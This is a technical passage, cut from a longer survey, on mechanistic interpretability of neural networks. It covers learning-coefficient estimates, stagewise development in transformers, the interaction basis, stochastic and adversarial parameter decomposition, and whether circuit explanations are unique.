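| Setting | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size h | the sampler explores too little and the estimate is too low | the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow |
| Pull γ | the sampler escapes to weights with lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | the pull hides the shape of the loss |
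| Number of steps | the estimate is too low | only computing time is lost |

The pull and τ together set a cutoff on curvature. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · τμ/(τμ + γ) to the estimate, which is close to ½ if μ is far above γ/τ and close to zero if μ is far below it. The pull also depends on distance in the raw weights, so rescaling a neuron can change an estimate even though it cannot change the true coefficient.

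Lau and colleagues recommend discarding all samples until the loss has stopped rising. To choose the step size, they estimate how often an exact sampler would accept the proposed steps, and aim for 90–95%. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that, in a small network with known critical points, a poorly chosen step size let the sampler escape to a different state with lower loss. The researchers had to set the step size by hand for each group of these points.

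Researchers can check estimates of the learning coefficient on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, because a formula gives the true values. Lau and colleagues built more than 500 such networks at random, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely followed the formula. They had to tune the estimator's settings separately for each network size. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides known local coefficients at particular weights in these networks, which researchers can use to compare samplers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact value for any polynomial in two variables, and notes that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge. For transformers the true values are unknown, so the accuracy found in linear networks may not carry over.

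### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers, no feedforward layers and about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of estimates, divided training into stages at the curve's plateaus, and looked for changes in the model during each stage.

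| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | the model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | it learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| after 17,000 | the researchers found no significant change |

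The first four stages appeared in all five training runs that started from different random weights. The coefficient fell during the third stage, so the model became more degenerate while it was still learning.

The researchers also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell over two late stages, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. They conjecture that these zeros explain part of the fall, because the output no longer responds to many other weights. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one of this model's four stage boundaries. Both statistics mostly reflect the steepest directions, whereas the coefficient counts a steep direction no more heavily than a moderately curved one.

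These stages are a useful guide to when something changed, but their exact boundaries depend on the smoothing and on how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in behaviour. They also used a much coarser resolution than the standard one, because their rule replaces the number of training examples n with the sampler's batch size m. With m = 100 this gives τ ≈ 22, while the standard rule would give about 72,000 for a million examples.

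### Single heads and particular data

A coefficient for the whole model cannot show where a change took place. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head in a model of the same design, by letting only that head's weights vary. The coefficients of heads with the same function changed in similar ways over training. In the second layer, heads that memorised many phrases tended to have higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets.

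They also measured the loss on different data. Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text at the end of training, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. The researchers then disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates but not the exact values, so the comparison between the two heads is better supported than either number.

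### A test on a billion-parameter model

Estimates also exist for larger models. On the Pythia family of language models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that the estimated coefficient correlates closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far one can compress a model. Ji and colleagues compared the geometry of Pythia-1B with a circuit they had identified by removing and replacing activations. The circuit completes nested brackets and consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward layers. They then measured the loss around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

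With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates described a region much wider than the area around the trained weights. When the researchers made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on that pull. They instead restricted the samples to weight settings that preserved the predictions, and calculated the contribution of curvature directly from the Hessian of a behavioural loss.

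The curvatures formed a continuous range with no gap between relevant and irrelevant directions. Raising the ratio τ/γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which lowers the curvature cutoff by a factor of 100, multiplied the estimate by about 15. An effective parameter count for a component of this model therefore means little unless the cutoff is stated. Close to the trained weights, curvature accounted for almost the entire estimate, and at a ratio of 10,000 the correction for quartic terms was typically about 0.03%. The interference that makes the Hessian misleading for w₁²w₂² hardly affected these estimates, so counting Hessian eigenvalues above a stated cutoff would have given nearly the same answer.

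At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated coefficients tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit. During training, changes in the number of constrained directions barely correlated with changes in the importance of the circuit's components (0.09). Those components became more influential along directions that were already constrained, which raises the curvature along those directions but not their number.

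### Why modular networks might be more degenerate

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it with each training example. After n examples, the region around a solution with average loss L has a probability of roughly e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n.

With enough data, the solution with the lower coefficient is therefore more likely at equal loss, as *Patterning* (2026) also explains. It can be more likely even if its loss is higher. For example, if its λ is lower by 10 and its loss is higher by 0.01, it is more likely under this formula until there are about 9,100 examples.

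Bushnaq and colleagues use this preference to argue that learning favours modular networks. If two modules share no activations, the behavioural loss is the sum of one loss for each module. Moving along a free direction in one module then leaves the free directions in the other still free, so the modules' degrees of freedom add up. If an activation in the first module feeds into the second, a weight change that alters this activation may stop a direction in the second from being free.

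For example, suppose each module has one free weight, and a connection of strength c adds c²w₁²w₂² to the loss. The effective parameter count of these two weights is 0 without the connection and 1 with it, when the added loss is zero only where w₁ or w₂ is zero. But if both weights stay between −1 and 1, the added loss is at most c², so a connection weaker than √ε has no visible effect at resolution ε.

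Bushnaq and colleagues extend this to connections of any strength w between √ε and 1. Such a connection removes a fraction 1 − 2 log w/log ε of the degrees of freedom that a connection of strength 1 would remove. At ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.01 removes none, and two connections of strength 0.1 together remove as many as one of strength 1. They propose searching for modules by dividing the network so that the connections between the parts remove as few degrees of freedom in total as possible.

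The argument has several gaps, most of which Bushnaq and colleagues point out. They hold the weights between modules fixed, although varying these weights could create more free directions or interfere with existing ones. Their rule for connection strength assumes that different connections impose independent constraints, which they consider unlikely in practice. A task may also have no low-loss modular solution, or so many non-modular ones that training usually finds one of those. The argument therefore gives a reason to look for modules but does not show that a trained network has them.

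### From Bayesian learning to trained networks

The preference for a low coefficient has been proved for Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through weight space. Lau and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar preference but do not prove it. In their experiments on an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. This is consistent with a preference for degenerate solutions, but those settings could also improve accuracy in some other way. The claim that training favours modular networks depends on how training arrives at its weights, but the coefficient describes the freedom around the trained weights regardless of how training reached them.

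A complex function can also have a low coefficient. In reply to a critic of singular learning theory, Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table, at w = 0, has a coefficient of 1/16, while the much simpler f₁, at w = 1, has a coefficient of 1/2. They consider the example contrived because a real network's weights do more than blend two fixed functions, but it shows that the coefficient measures how hard a function is to specify within a given architecture.

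Another objection is that the definition requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, and trained networks rarely are. The behavioural loss avoids this problem because it always has a minimum at the trained weights. Its coefficient is at least as high as that of the training loss, because fewer weight changes leave it unchanged. Hoogland and colleagues used the training loss even early in training and obtained stable estimates with a strong enough pull. They speculate that the sampler responds to some other loss, for which the current weights are a critical point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) suggests that this could be a loss that includes only the patterns the model has learned so far, but does not fully resolve the question.

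The most serious limitation for explaining weights is that a single number cannot identify the free directions. The losses w₁² and w₂² both have λ = 1/2, but the first leaves only w₂ free and the second only w₁. Estimates for single heads and particular datasets narrow the search. *Structural Inference* (2025) goes further. It measures how each component of a 3-million-parameter transformer responds to small changes in the data, and uses these responses to separate known groups of heads. It also notes that the effect of the SGLD settings on such measurements remains poorly understood.

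An analyst who needs to know which directions are free can take candidates from the Hessian and check them using the coefficient λ. If 2λ is greater than the rank of the Hessian, then either the loss rises when some of the apparently free directions are combined, or it rises along some of them too slowly to show up in the Hessian.

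## Splitting the weights into parts that tolerate degeneracy

An analyst can also try to describe a network in terms of parts that don't depend on unused or arbitrary weights. One way is to choose new coordinates for each layer's activations, and another is to split the weights into a sum of parts.

### The interaction basis

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed describing each layer in coordinates they call the interaction basis. It omits directions that the activations never use on the data, and directions that have no effect on the output. One finds it for a layer in three steps:

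1. Average the pairwise products of the layer's activations over the dataset to get a matrix G. Rotate the activations to the eigenvectors of G, drop those with eigenvalue zero, and divide each remaining coordinate by its root mean square. This is called whitening, and it turns G into the identity matrix.
2. In the whitened coordinates, average the pairwise products of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the activations. This gives a matrix M. Rotate the activations again, to the eigenvectors of M. The second rotation doesn't undo the whitening, because the identity matrix looks the same from every angle.
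3. Drop the directions in which M has eigenvalue zero, and rescale the rest.

In the earlier example, h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on all the data, so the incoming weights (4, 1, 2), (3, 0, 3) and (6, 3, 0) all gave a neuron the sum 6h₁ + 3h₂. Suppose the output depends on these activations only through that neuron. Whitening drops the unused direction (1, 1, −1), and the last step keeps only one coordinate, which is proportional to 6h₁ + 3h₂. All three weight settings therefore give the same description.

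The same holds for any invertible change of coordinates. If one replaces a layer's activations h by Rh and the next weight matrix W by WR⁻¹, whitening still turns G into the identity. The whitened versions of the original and the transformed layer can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the eigenvectors of M change by the same rotation or reflection. The final coordinates are therefore the same up to sign, unless M has repeated eigenvalues. Reordering neurons, rescaling them and rotating the residual stream are changes of this kind, so the analyst need not remove them one at a time.

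Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason to expect such a description to be simpler. In a fully connected ReLU network, each degree of freedom from dependent activations or synchronised neurons can be used to disconnect at least one pair of features in neighbouring layers. For example, changing the weights from (4, 1, 2) to (6, 3, 0) disconnects h₃ from the neuron. In a network without activation functions, the interaction basis leaves only one-to-one connections between layers. They do not know whether the basis separates interactions as far as possible in ordinary networks. In their derivation, they assume that activations and gradients vary independently and that different layers can be treated separately.

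### Tests on addition, images and language

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that needs less computation. It uses the gradients of the next layer's features instead of the final outputs, and works backwards from the last layer. They compared it with principal components, which reflect how the activations vary but not what they affect. To measure how densely the features interact, they estimated the strength of every connection between neighbouring layers and removed the weakest until performance fell by a set amount.

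| Networks | Connections needed, compared with principal components | Features, compared with principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Five one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113 | fewer in attention in all five, fewer in the feedforward layer in three | fewer irrelevant ones, but no consistent gain in clarity |
| Five small image classifiers (CIFAR-10) | fewer in every layer of all five | one direction separates animals from vehicles |
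| TinyStories-1M, a language model with a million parameters | fewer in attention and feedforward layers | no easier to interpret |
| GPT-2 small | slightly fewer in some layers | no easier to interpret |

The addition networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a clear feature should contain mostly one frequency. In four of the five networks, the local interaction basis was no better than principal components at finding such features. But it was better at leaving out features with no effect on the answer. In the middle layer, the researchers counted about 14 features with no effect among the principal components of the five networks, and 3 in the local interaction basis.

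The clearest success was the animal–vehicle direction in the final layer. This one direction separated the two groups with a score of 0.932 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.946 for the whole classifier. Setting the value along this direction to the average for the correct group raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms what the direction represents, but it does not make a better classifier, because the intervention uses the true labels.

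In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. Most of the others examined had no clear meaning. Removing 80–95% of the connections in either basis raised the loss by at most 0.1, but the remaining connections were still too dense to read, and the researchers found no sign of separate modules. Replacing arbitrary coordinates therefore does not guarantee a readable description.

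Bushnaq and colleagues suspect their method failed on language models because it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Networks can store more features than that by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. No change of basis can then give each feature its own coordinate.

### Parts that an input does not need

Splitting the weights into a sum avoids this limit, because a sum can have any number of terms. Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts that add up to the trained weights, such that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. Unlike sparse training, it doesn't change the model.

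Consider again the network 2 ReLU(x₁) + 5 ReLU(x₂), and treat the incoming weights of each neuron as one part.

| Input | Output | Part for neuron 1 | Part for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 12 | needed | needed |
| (3, −1) | 6 | needed | removable |
| (−1, 3) | 15 | removable | needed |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | removable | removable |

Neither part can be removed on the whole dataset, so a search for weight changes that preserve every output would not reveal that each can be removed on some inputs. The inputs on which a part is needed show what it does. Degeneracy on single inputs can therefore be used to find the network's parts, although it would complicate a measurement of the whole network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that their method finds the relevant subsets of the data automatically, whereas an analyst must choose them before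 using a learning coefficient refined to particular data.

On a single input, however, almost any weight can change if others compensate. Requiring the same parts to serve every input limits this freedom but doesn't rule out decompositions that explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one in their 2026 study of a language model. It gives each training input its own part, which reproduces the right output for that input, and adds one more part so that the parts sum to the original weights.

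For example, suppose the network computes 2x and has three training inputs. Its weight can be split into a part with weight 2 for each input and a fourth part with weight −4. The four parts add up to 2, and each input needs only its own part. But if we keep the first input's part and another input's part, the output becomes 4x. If we keep the first input's part and partially remove the other three, the total weight can be anything from −2 to 6.

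Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination, fully or partially. This also lets an analyst combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both.

On that input, each unneeded part provides one free direction, along which the weights can move from the part's full strength down to zero. The requirement is that these directions do not interfere with one another in the way the two directions did in the example with loss w₁²w₂².

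### From attributions to adversaries

Braun and colleagues' attribution-based method, introduced in January 2025, uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring parts, k per input on average, and trains those parts to reproduce the original output. Other terms in the loss make the parts add up to the trained weights and keep their matrices close to low rank.

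The attribution-based method was tested on small networks whose correct parts were known. One network stores five features in two dimensions, using a 2 × 5 matrix. A singular value decomposition of that matrix has at most two parts, but the attribution-based method found all five. The parts it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine 0.998) but were about 11% too short. The method also separated 100 functions that another network computed with 50 neurons. When those neurons were spread over two layers, it still mostly worked, although more of the parts mixed two functions.

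Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much memory for large models. The user also had to choose k in advance, and the results were sensitive to that choice. The method also relied on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes and can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a part entirely.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems in June 2025. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents,

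W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, V_c, and writes to another, U_c. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can still find features in superposition. Computations that need several ranks or layers require a later step that groups subcomponents.

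Instead of choosing k, the method trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on a given input. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means that it can be removed. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, for example, the subcomponent runs at 65% of its strength. One term in the loss penalises any change in the output, and another penalises high importance. The predicted importance can therefore fall to zero only where random removal does little harm. The method avoided the shrinkage of the attribution-based version and also worked on two harder test networks.

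Random removal can still miss harmful combinations. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each change an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, so they cancel. Random masks typically move the output by about 0.09, but removing only the 500 parts that lower it raises it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only with random removal allowed combinations that made a language model's predictions worse than random ones.

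Their adversarial version, published in April 2026, also trains against an opponent that adjusts r to do as much damage as possible. They do not want complete robustness, since a network with many circuits in superposition contains small interference terms that cancel, as in the example. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the opponent use the same r for every text in a batch, so that it exploits systematic flaws rather than the noise on one text.

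The 2026 version also corrects a fault in the subcomponents. A rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations that are rarely needed at the same time, and the penalty on importance does not favor separating them. The 2026 version therefore introduces a new penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which a subcomponent is needed. In a batch of 1,000 positions, the penalty is 4.48 for one subcomponent needed at 500 positions, but 3.99 in total for two subcomponents needed at 250 each.

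In April 2025, between the attribution-based and stochastic methods, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey published the local loss landscape decomposition mentioned earlier. For each input, the method takes the gradient of the difference between the network's output and a reference output. It looks for low-rank directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. These directions need not add up to the weights, so they show which changes to the weights would affect which inputs, but not what the existing weights consist of. Because the method relies on gradients, it does not test what happens when a whole part is removed.

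### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, about 10,000 stayed in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these (2.1%) at each position in a text. The average per layer ranged from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last.

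The researchers measured how much these subcomponents explain by running the model with different sets of them. They also report how much of the original training it would take to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
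| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sum of the subcomponents performs almost as well as the original weights. Keeping only the 205 or so that the method marks as needed at a position raises the loss by 0.23, as if the model had received only 12% of its training. The subcomponents marked as unneeded therefore still contribute to the model's performance.

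Adversarial removal does much more damage. The table gives the divergence between the original and altered models' predictions after different numbers of steps in the search for a harmful combination.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The divergences in the last two rows are far higher, even though the search could weaken each part only as far as the method had marked it as unneeded. So the condition that these parts can be removed in any combination does not hold in general.

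Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, but they do not know how much is necessary. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals an analyst would actually make. For example, if someone removes the subcomponents that matter for biology, the model should behave as before on other subjects. This is a reasonable standard for editing a model, but an explanation of the whole network needs a stricter one, because combining many local explanations means testing many combinations.

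Many of the subcomponents have clear roles. Subcomponents in attention layers usually span several heads. In one layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". The researchers also traced how strongly subcomponents influence one another on particular texts. This tracing shows where information flows but not what function each step computes, so the researchers describe their explanations as incomplete.

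The paper also compares the method with transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider approximation in which few units are active at a time. When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition preserved the model's performance better than transcoders did for a given number of active elements. It had no clear advantage when the two were trained on matching objectives, although it depended less on the training objective than transcoders did.

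The hand edit mentioned earlier tested whether the parts are useful. The researchers took one subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes to, so that the model would continue with "o" and produce a surprised face. They compared this edit with small trained add-ons to the same matrix. An add-on trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more across the rest of the data. The researchers chose emoticons because the model has a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the test does not show how well such edits work in general.

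### Checking the method against the symmetries

The following is an analysis of the published formulas, not a result from the papers. Suppose a parameter symmetry replaces a weight matrix W by AWB⁻¹, where W multiplies the activations from the left. We can transform the decomposition the same way by replacing U_c with AU_c and V_c with (B⁻¹)ᵀV_c. Each subcomponent U_cV_cᵀ then becomes A(U_cV_cᵀ)B⁻¹, which still has rank one. The difference Δ between W and the sum of its subcomponents becomes AΔB⁻¹.

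| Quantity | Rotation or reordering | Rescaling or general invertible map |
|---|---|---|
| Output under any given masks | unchanged | unchanged |
| Penalties on importance and frequency, for given importances | unchanged | unchanged |
| Importance predictor, stochastic version | unchanged | unchanged |
| Importance predictor, adversarial version | can adapt exactly | cannot in general adapt exactly |
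| Squared-error penalty on the leftover | unchanged | changes |
| Low-rank penalty, attribution-based version | unchanged | changes |

The symmetry leaves the output unchanged because it commutes with masking. For any masks, the new masked matrix is A times the old masked matrix times B⁻¹, and an exact symmetry preserves the output at every weight setting, including the masked one. The masks vary between tokens, but A and B do not, so they still cancel between a query at one position and a key at another. An adversary therefore finds the same harmful combinations in both networks.

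The penalty on the leftover is the sum of its squared entries, averaged over all decomposed weights. Rotations preserve this sum, but other maps do not. Suppose the squared entries of the leftover sum to 1 for each of a head's value and output matrices. Multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 leaves the head's function unchanged but raises the total from 2 to 100.01. The penalty would then push training to fit the value matrix much more strongly than the output matrix. Folding the normalisation gains into the next matrices also changes the penalty.

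How much this matters depends on the size of the leftover. If the leftover is zero, which the number of subcomponents allows, it stays zero under every symmetry. The penalty can affect the result only when leaving some leftover improves other terms in the loss. The 67-million-parameter model uses GELU, so the problem applies to its attention heads but not to the rescaling of its neurons.

The stochastic version predicts importance from a single number, the dot product of V_c with the incoming activations. The transformations of V_c and the activations cancel in this product, so the predicted importance is the same in equivalent networks. The adversarial version takes all the activation vectors as input, each divided by its root mean square. Its first linear layer can undo a rotation of the activations, but not every rescaling of their coordinates. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have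 length 5, but doubling the first coordinate gives lengths of 7.2 and 8.5, so the normalisation divides the two vectors by different amounts.

The attribution-based version limits rank by penalising powers of the singular values, which an invertible map can change even though it preserves the rank. Braun and colleagues also point out that the method may assign a higher rank to a network that spreads a computation across several layers than to one that carries out essentially the same computation in a single layer.

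To measure how active a subcomponent is, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply the dot product by the length of U_c. Otherwise, doubling V_c and halving U_c would double the measured activity without changing the subcomponent. Their measure doesn't depend on how scale is split between the two vectors, but the length of U_c still changes under a general map between the value and output matrices. Whether one value subcomponent is more active than another may therefore depend on the coordinates inside the head. A subcomponent's causal importance doesn't depend on these coordinates, provided it is carried over with the subcomponent.

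None of this covers freedom that exists only at particular weights. For example, a second-layer ReLU neuron with incoming weights (−1, −2) and no bias never fires, so its outgoing weights can be anything. But if a decomposition writes (−1, −2) as (3, 0) + (−4, −2), removing the second part lets the neuron fire, and its outgoing weights then affect the output. Two networks that differ only in those outgoing weights therefore have the same outputs but can respond differently to the same removal.

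Degeneracy that exists only on the dataset also remains. In the example with h₃ = h₁ + h₂, one decomposition can treat (4, 1, 2) as a single part. Another can split it into (3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, −1), where no input in the dataset needs the second part. In both decompositions, the parts sum exactly to the weights and each input needs only one part, so no term in the adversarial method's loss is lower for one than for the other. The interaction basis gives a single answer because it describes only what happens on the data. Parameter decomposition has to account for the weights themselves, including their effect on inputs where h₃ differs from h₁ + h₂, and the data do not determine how to divide that effect among the parts.

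## Judging whether an explanation is unique

Two accurate explanations of a network can differ because the analysts chose different coordinates, divided the same weights into different parts, or used data that do not distinguish two functions. Only a difference in coordinates is harmless, because analysts can then translate every statement in one explanation into the other without changing any prediction.

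### Three ways for explanations to differ

The earlier examples include a case of each.

| Source of the difference | First explanation | Second explanation | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | neuron 1 has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 | it has (0.3, 0.4) and 20 | nothing but the numbers |
| Function outside the data | 2 ReLU(x₁) + 5 ReLU(x₂) | 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₂) | the output at (3, −1), 6 against 4 |
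| Division into parts | (4, 1, 2) is one part | (3, 0, 3) and (1, 1, −1) are two | how many mechanisms there are |

The explanations in the first row agree even on the effects of interventions. Halving the outgoing weight from 2 to 1 in one version has the same effect as halving it from 20 to 10 in the other. In the second row, a new input shows which explanation is right. In the third, both explanations describe the same weights, so no input to the intact network can distinguish them.

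Such ties can occur even when the data cover every direction. For example, a layer that copies two numbers, so that its weight matrix is the identity, might receive (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. One decomposition has a part for each coordinate, and another has one part for the sum of the coordinates and one for their difference.

| Input | Coordinate parts needed | Sum and difference parts needed |
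|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

Both decompositions add up exactly to the weights and need an average of 1.5 parts per input. A part is unneeded on an input if it outputs zero there. No decomposition into rank-one parts does better, because each part outputs zero on at most one of the four inputs and the matrix requires at least two parts. Six decompositions reach this minimum, one for each pair of inputs, with each part outputting zero on a different input in the pair. But the claim "the network uses a single mechanism on (1, 0)" is true under the first decomposition and false under the second.

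### One network decomposed twice

To test how much this matters in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues ran adversarial parameter decomposition on the same network with different random seeds. The method splits the weights into rank-one subcomponents. Both runs decomposed the same weights, so parameter symmetries can't explain any difference between their results.

They compared the runs by mean maximum cosine similarity. For each object in the first run, one finds the object in the second run that points in the most similar direction, then averages these best cosines:

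MMCS(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ over a in A of max over b in B of cos(a, b).

A score of 1 means that every object in A exactly matches the direction of some object in B. For a subcomponent UVᵀ, one can compare the write vector U, the read vector V or the whole matrix. Reversing the signs of both U and V leaves UVᵀ unchanged, so a comparison of U or V alone should ignore sign.

| Objects compared | Score between runs |
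|---|---|
| Subcomponents, write vectors U | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, read vectors V | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on local error | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on local error | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 |

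Transcoders, as described earlier, are wider, sparser replacements for layers. Training on local error makes each transcoder match its own layer's output, while end-to-end training makes the whole model with transcoders match the original model's predictions.

Before training, the subcomponents scored 0.13 for either vector and 0.01 for whole matrices. The 0.13 is about what chance would give, since the best match among 1,600 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.12, compared with about 0.04 for a typical pair. The trained runs therefore share a good deal of structure, though far from all of it.

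The score for whole matrices looks much worse than the scores for single vectors, but it is on a different scale. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their vectors:

cos(UVᵀ, U′V′ᵀ) = cos(U, U′) · cos(V, V′).

In the copying example, the vectors of the two decompositions are 45 degrees apart, so the vectors score 0.71 and the matrices score 0.5. A matrix score of 0.28 corresponds to a score of about 0.53 for each vector, or an angle of 58 degrees. The 0.28 therefore adds little evidence of disagreement beyond the scores of 0.48 and 0.52.

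The average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. A score of 0.28 could mean that every subcomponent has a mediocre match, or that about a quarter of them recur exactly and the rest have no counterpart. These cases have very different consequences for an analyst, especially if the recurring subcomponents are the ones the network depends on most often. Several subcomponents can also share the same best match, so a high score does not guarantee a one-to-one correspondence.

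### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

A procedure can give the same answer every time and still miss the network's parts. A singular value decomposition returns the same directions on every run if the singular values differ, but it cannot find more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

Agreement between transcoders depends on the training objective. On the same network, per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained on local error and 0.44 when trained end to end. Locally trained transcoders have to reproduce every activation, including those with no effect on the output, which leaves less room for different solutions. In the comparison described earlier, however, they preserved the model's performance less well than the decomposition did for a given number of active elements.

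Explanations that agree between seeds can still depend on other settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared a per-layer transcoder with one eight times larger, 57% of the smaller one's features had more than one match in the larger. The larger transcoder seems to have split features that the smaller one left whole. For decompositions of different sizes, the figure was only 2.7%, but this is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because the decompositions matched poorly overall, which left fewer subcomponents that could have more than one match.

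A more direct test of faithfulness changes the conditions under which the replacement runs. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward layers with per-layer transcoders trained end to end on the original model's activations. The loss rose by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder still received those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when it received activations altered by the earlier replacements. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition tested, so it did worse than the best transcoders on the original activations but did not rely on receiving them.

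Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the runs may have found equally good decompositions, as in the copying example, or training may have stopped at different imperfect ones. An analyst could tell these apart by comparing the runs' losses and their resistance to the same adversary, then checking whether both decompositions predict the result of the same edit. As reported earlier, an adversary could destroy the model's predictions by removing only parts marked as unneeded. Until decompositions withstand such removals, a score of 0.28 does not establish that many faithful ones exist.

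### Many circuits that pass the same tests

In very small networks, researchers can list all the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran its subnetworks in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in one of these circuits as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

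They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry the intermediate values. A placement of these values in neurons passed if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm. All these explanations are of one fixed set of weights, so they are not symmetric copies of one another.

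Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once lowered the number, up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring sparse circuits can determine which explanation is right, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a quite different algorithm.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper from a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), supports this doubt. In small networks trained on Boolean tasks, methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, and wider layers again produced a larger number of equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks reduced the networks to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits, so the number of circuits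 can overstate the number of mechanisms.

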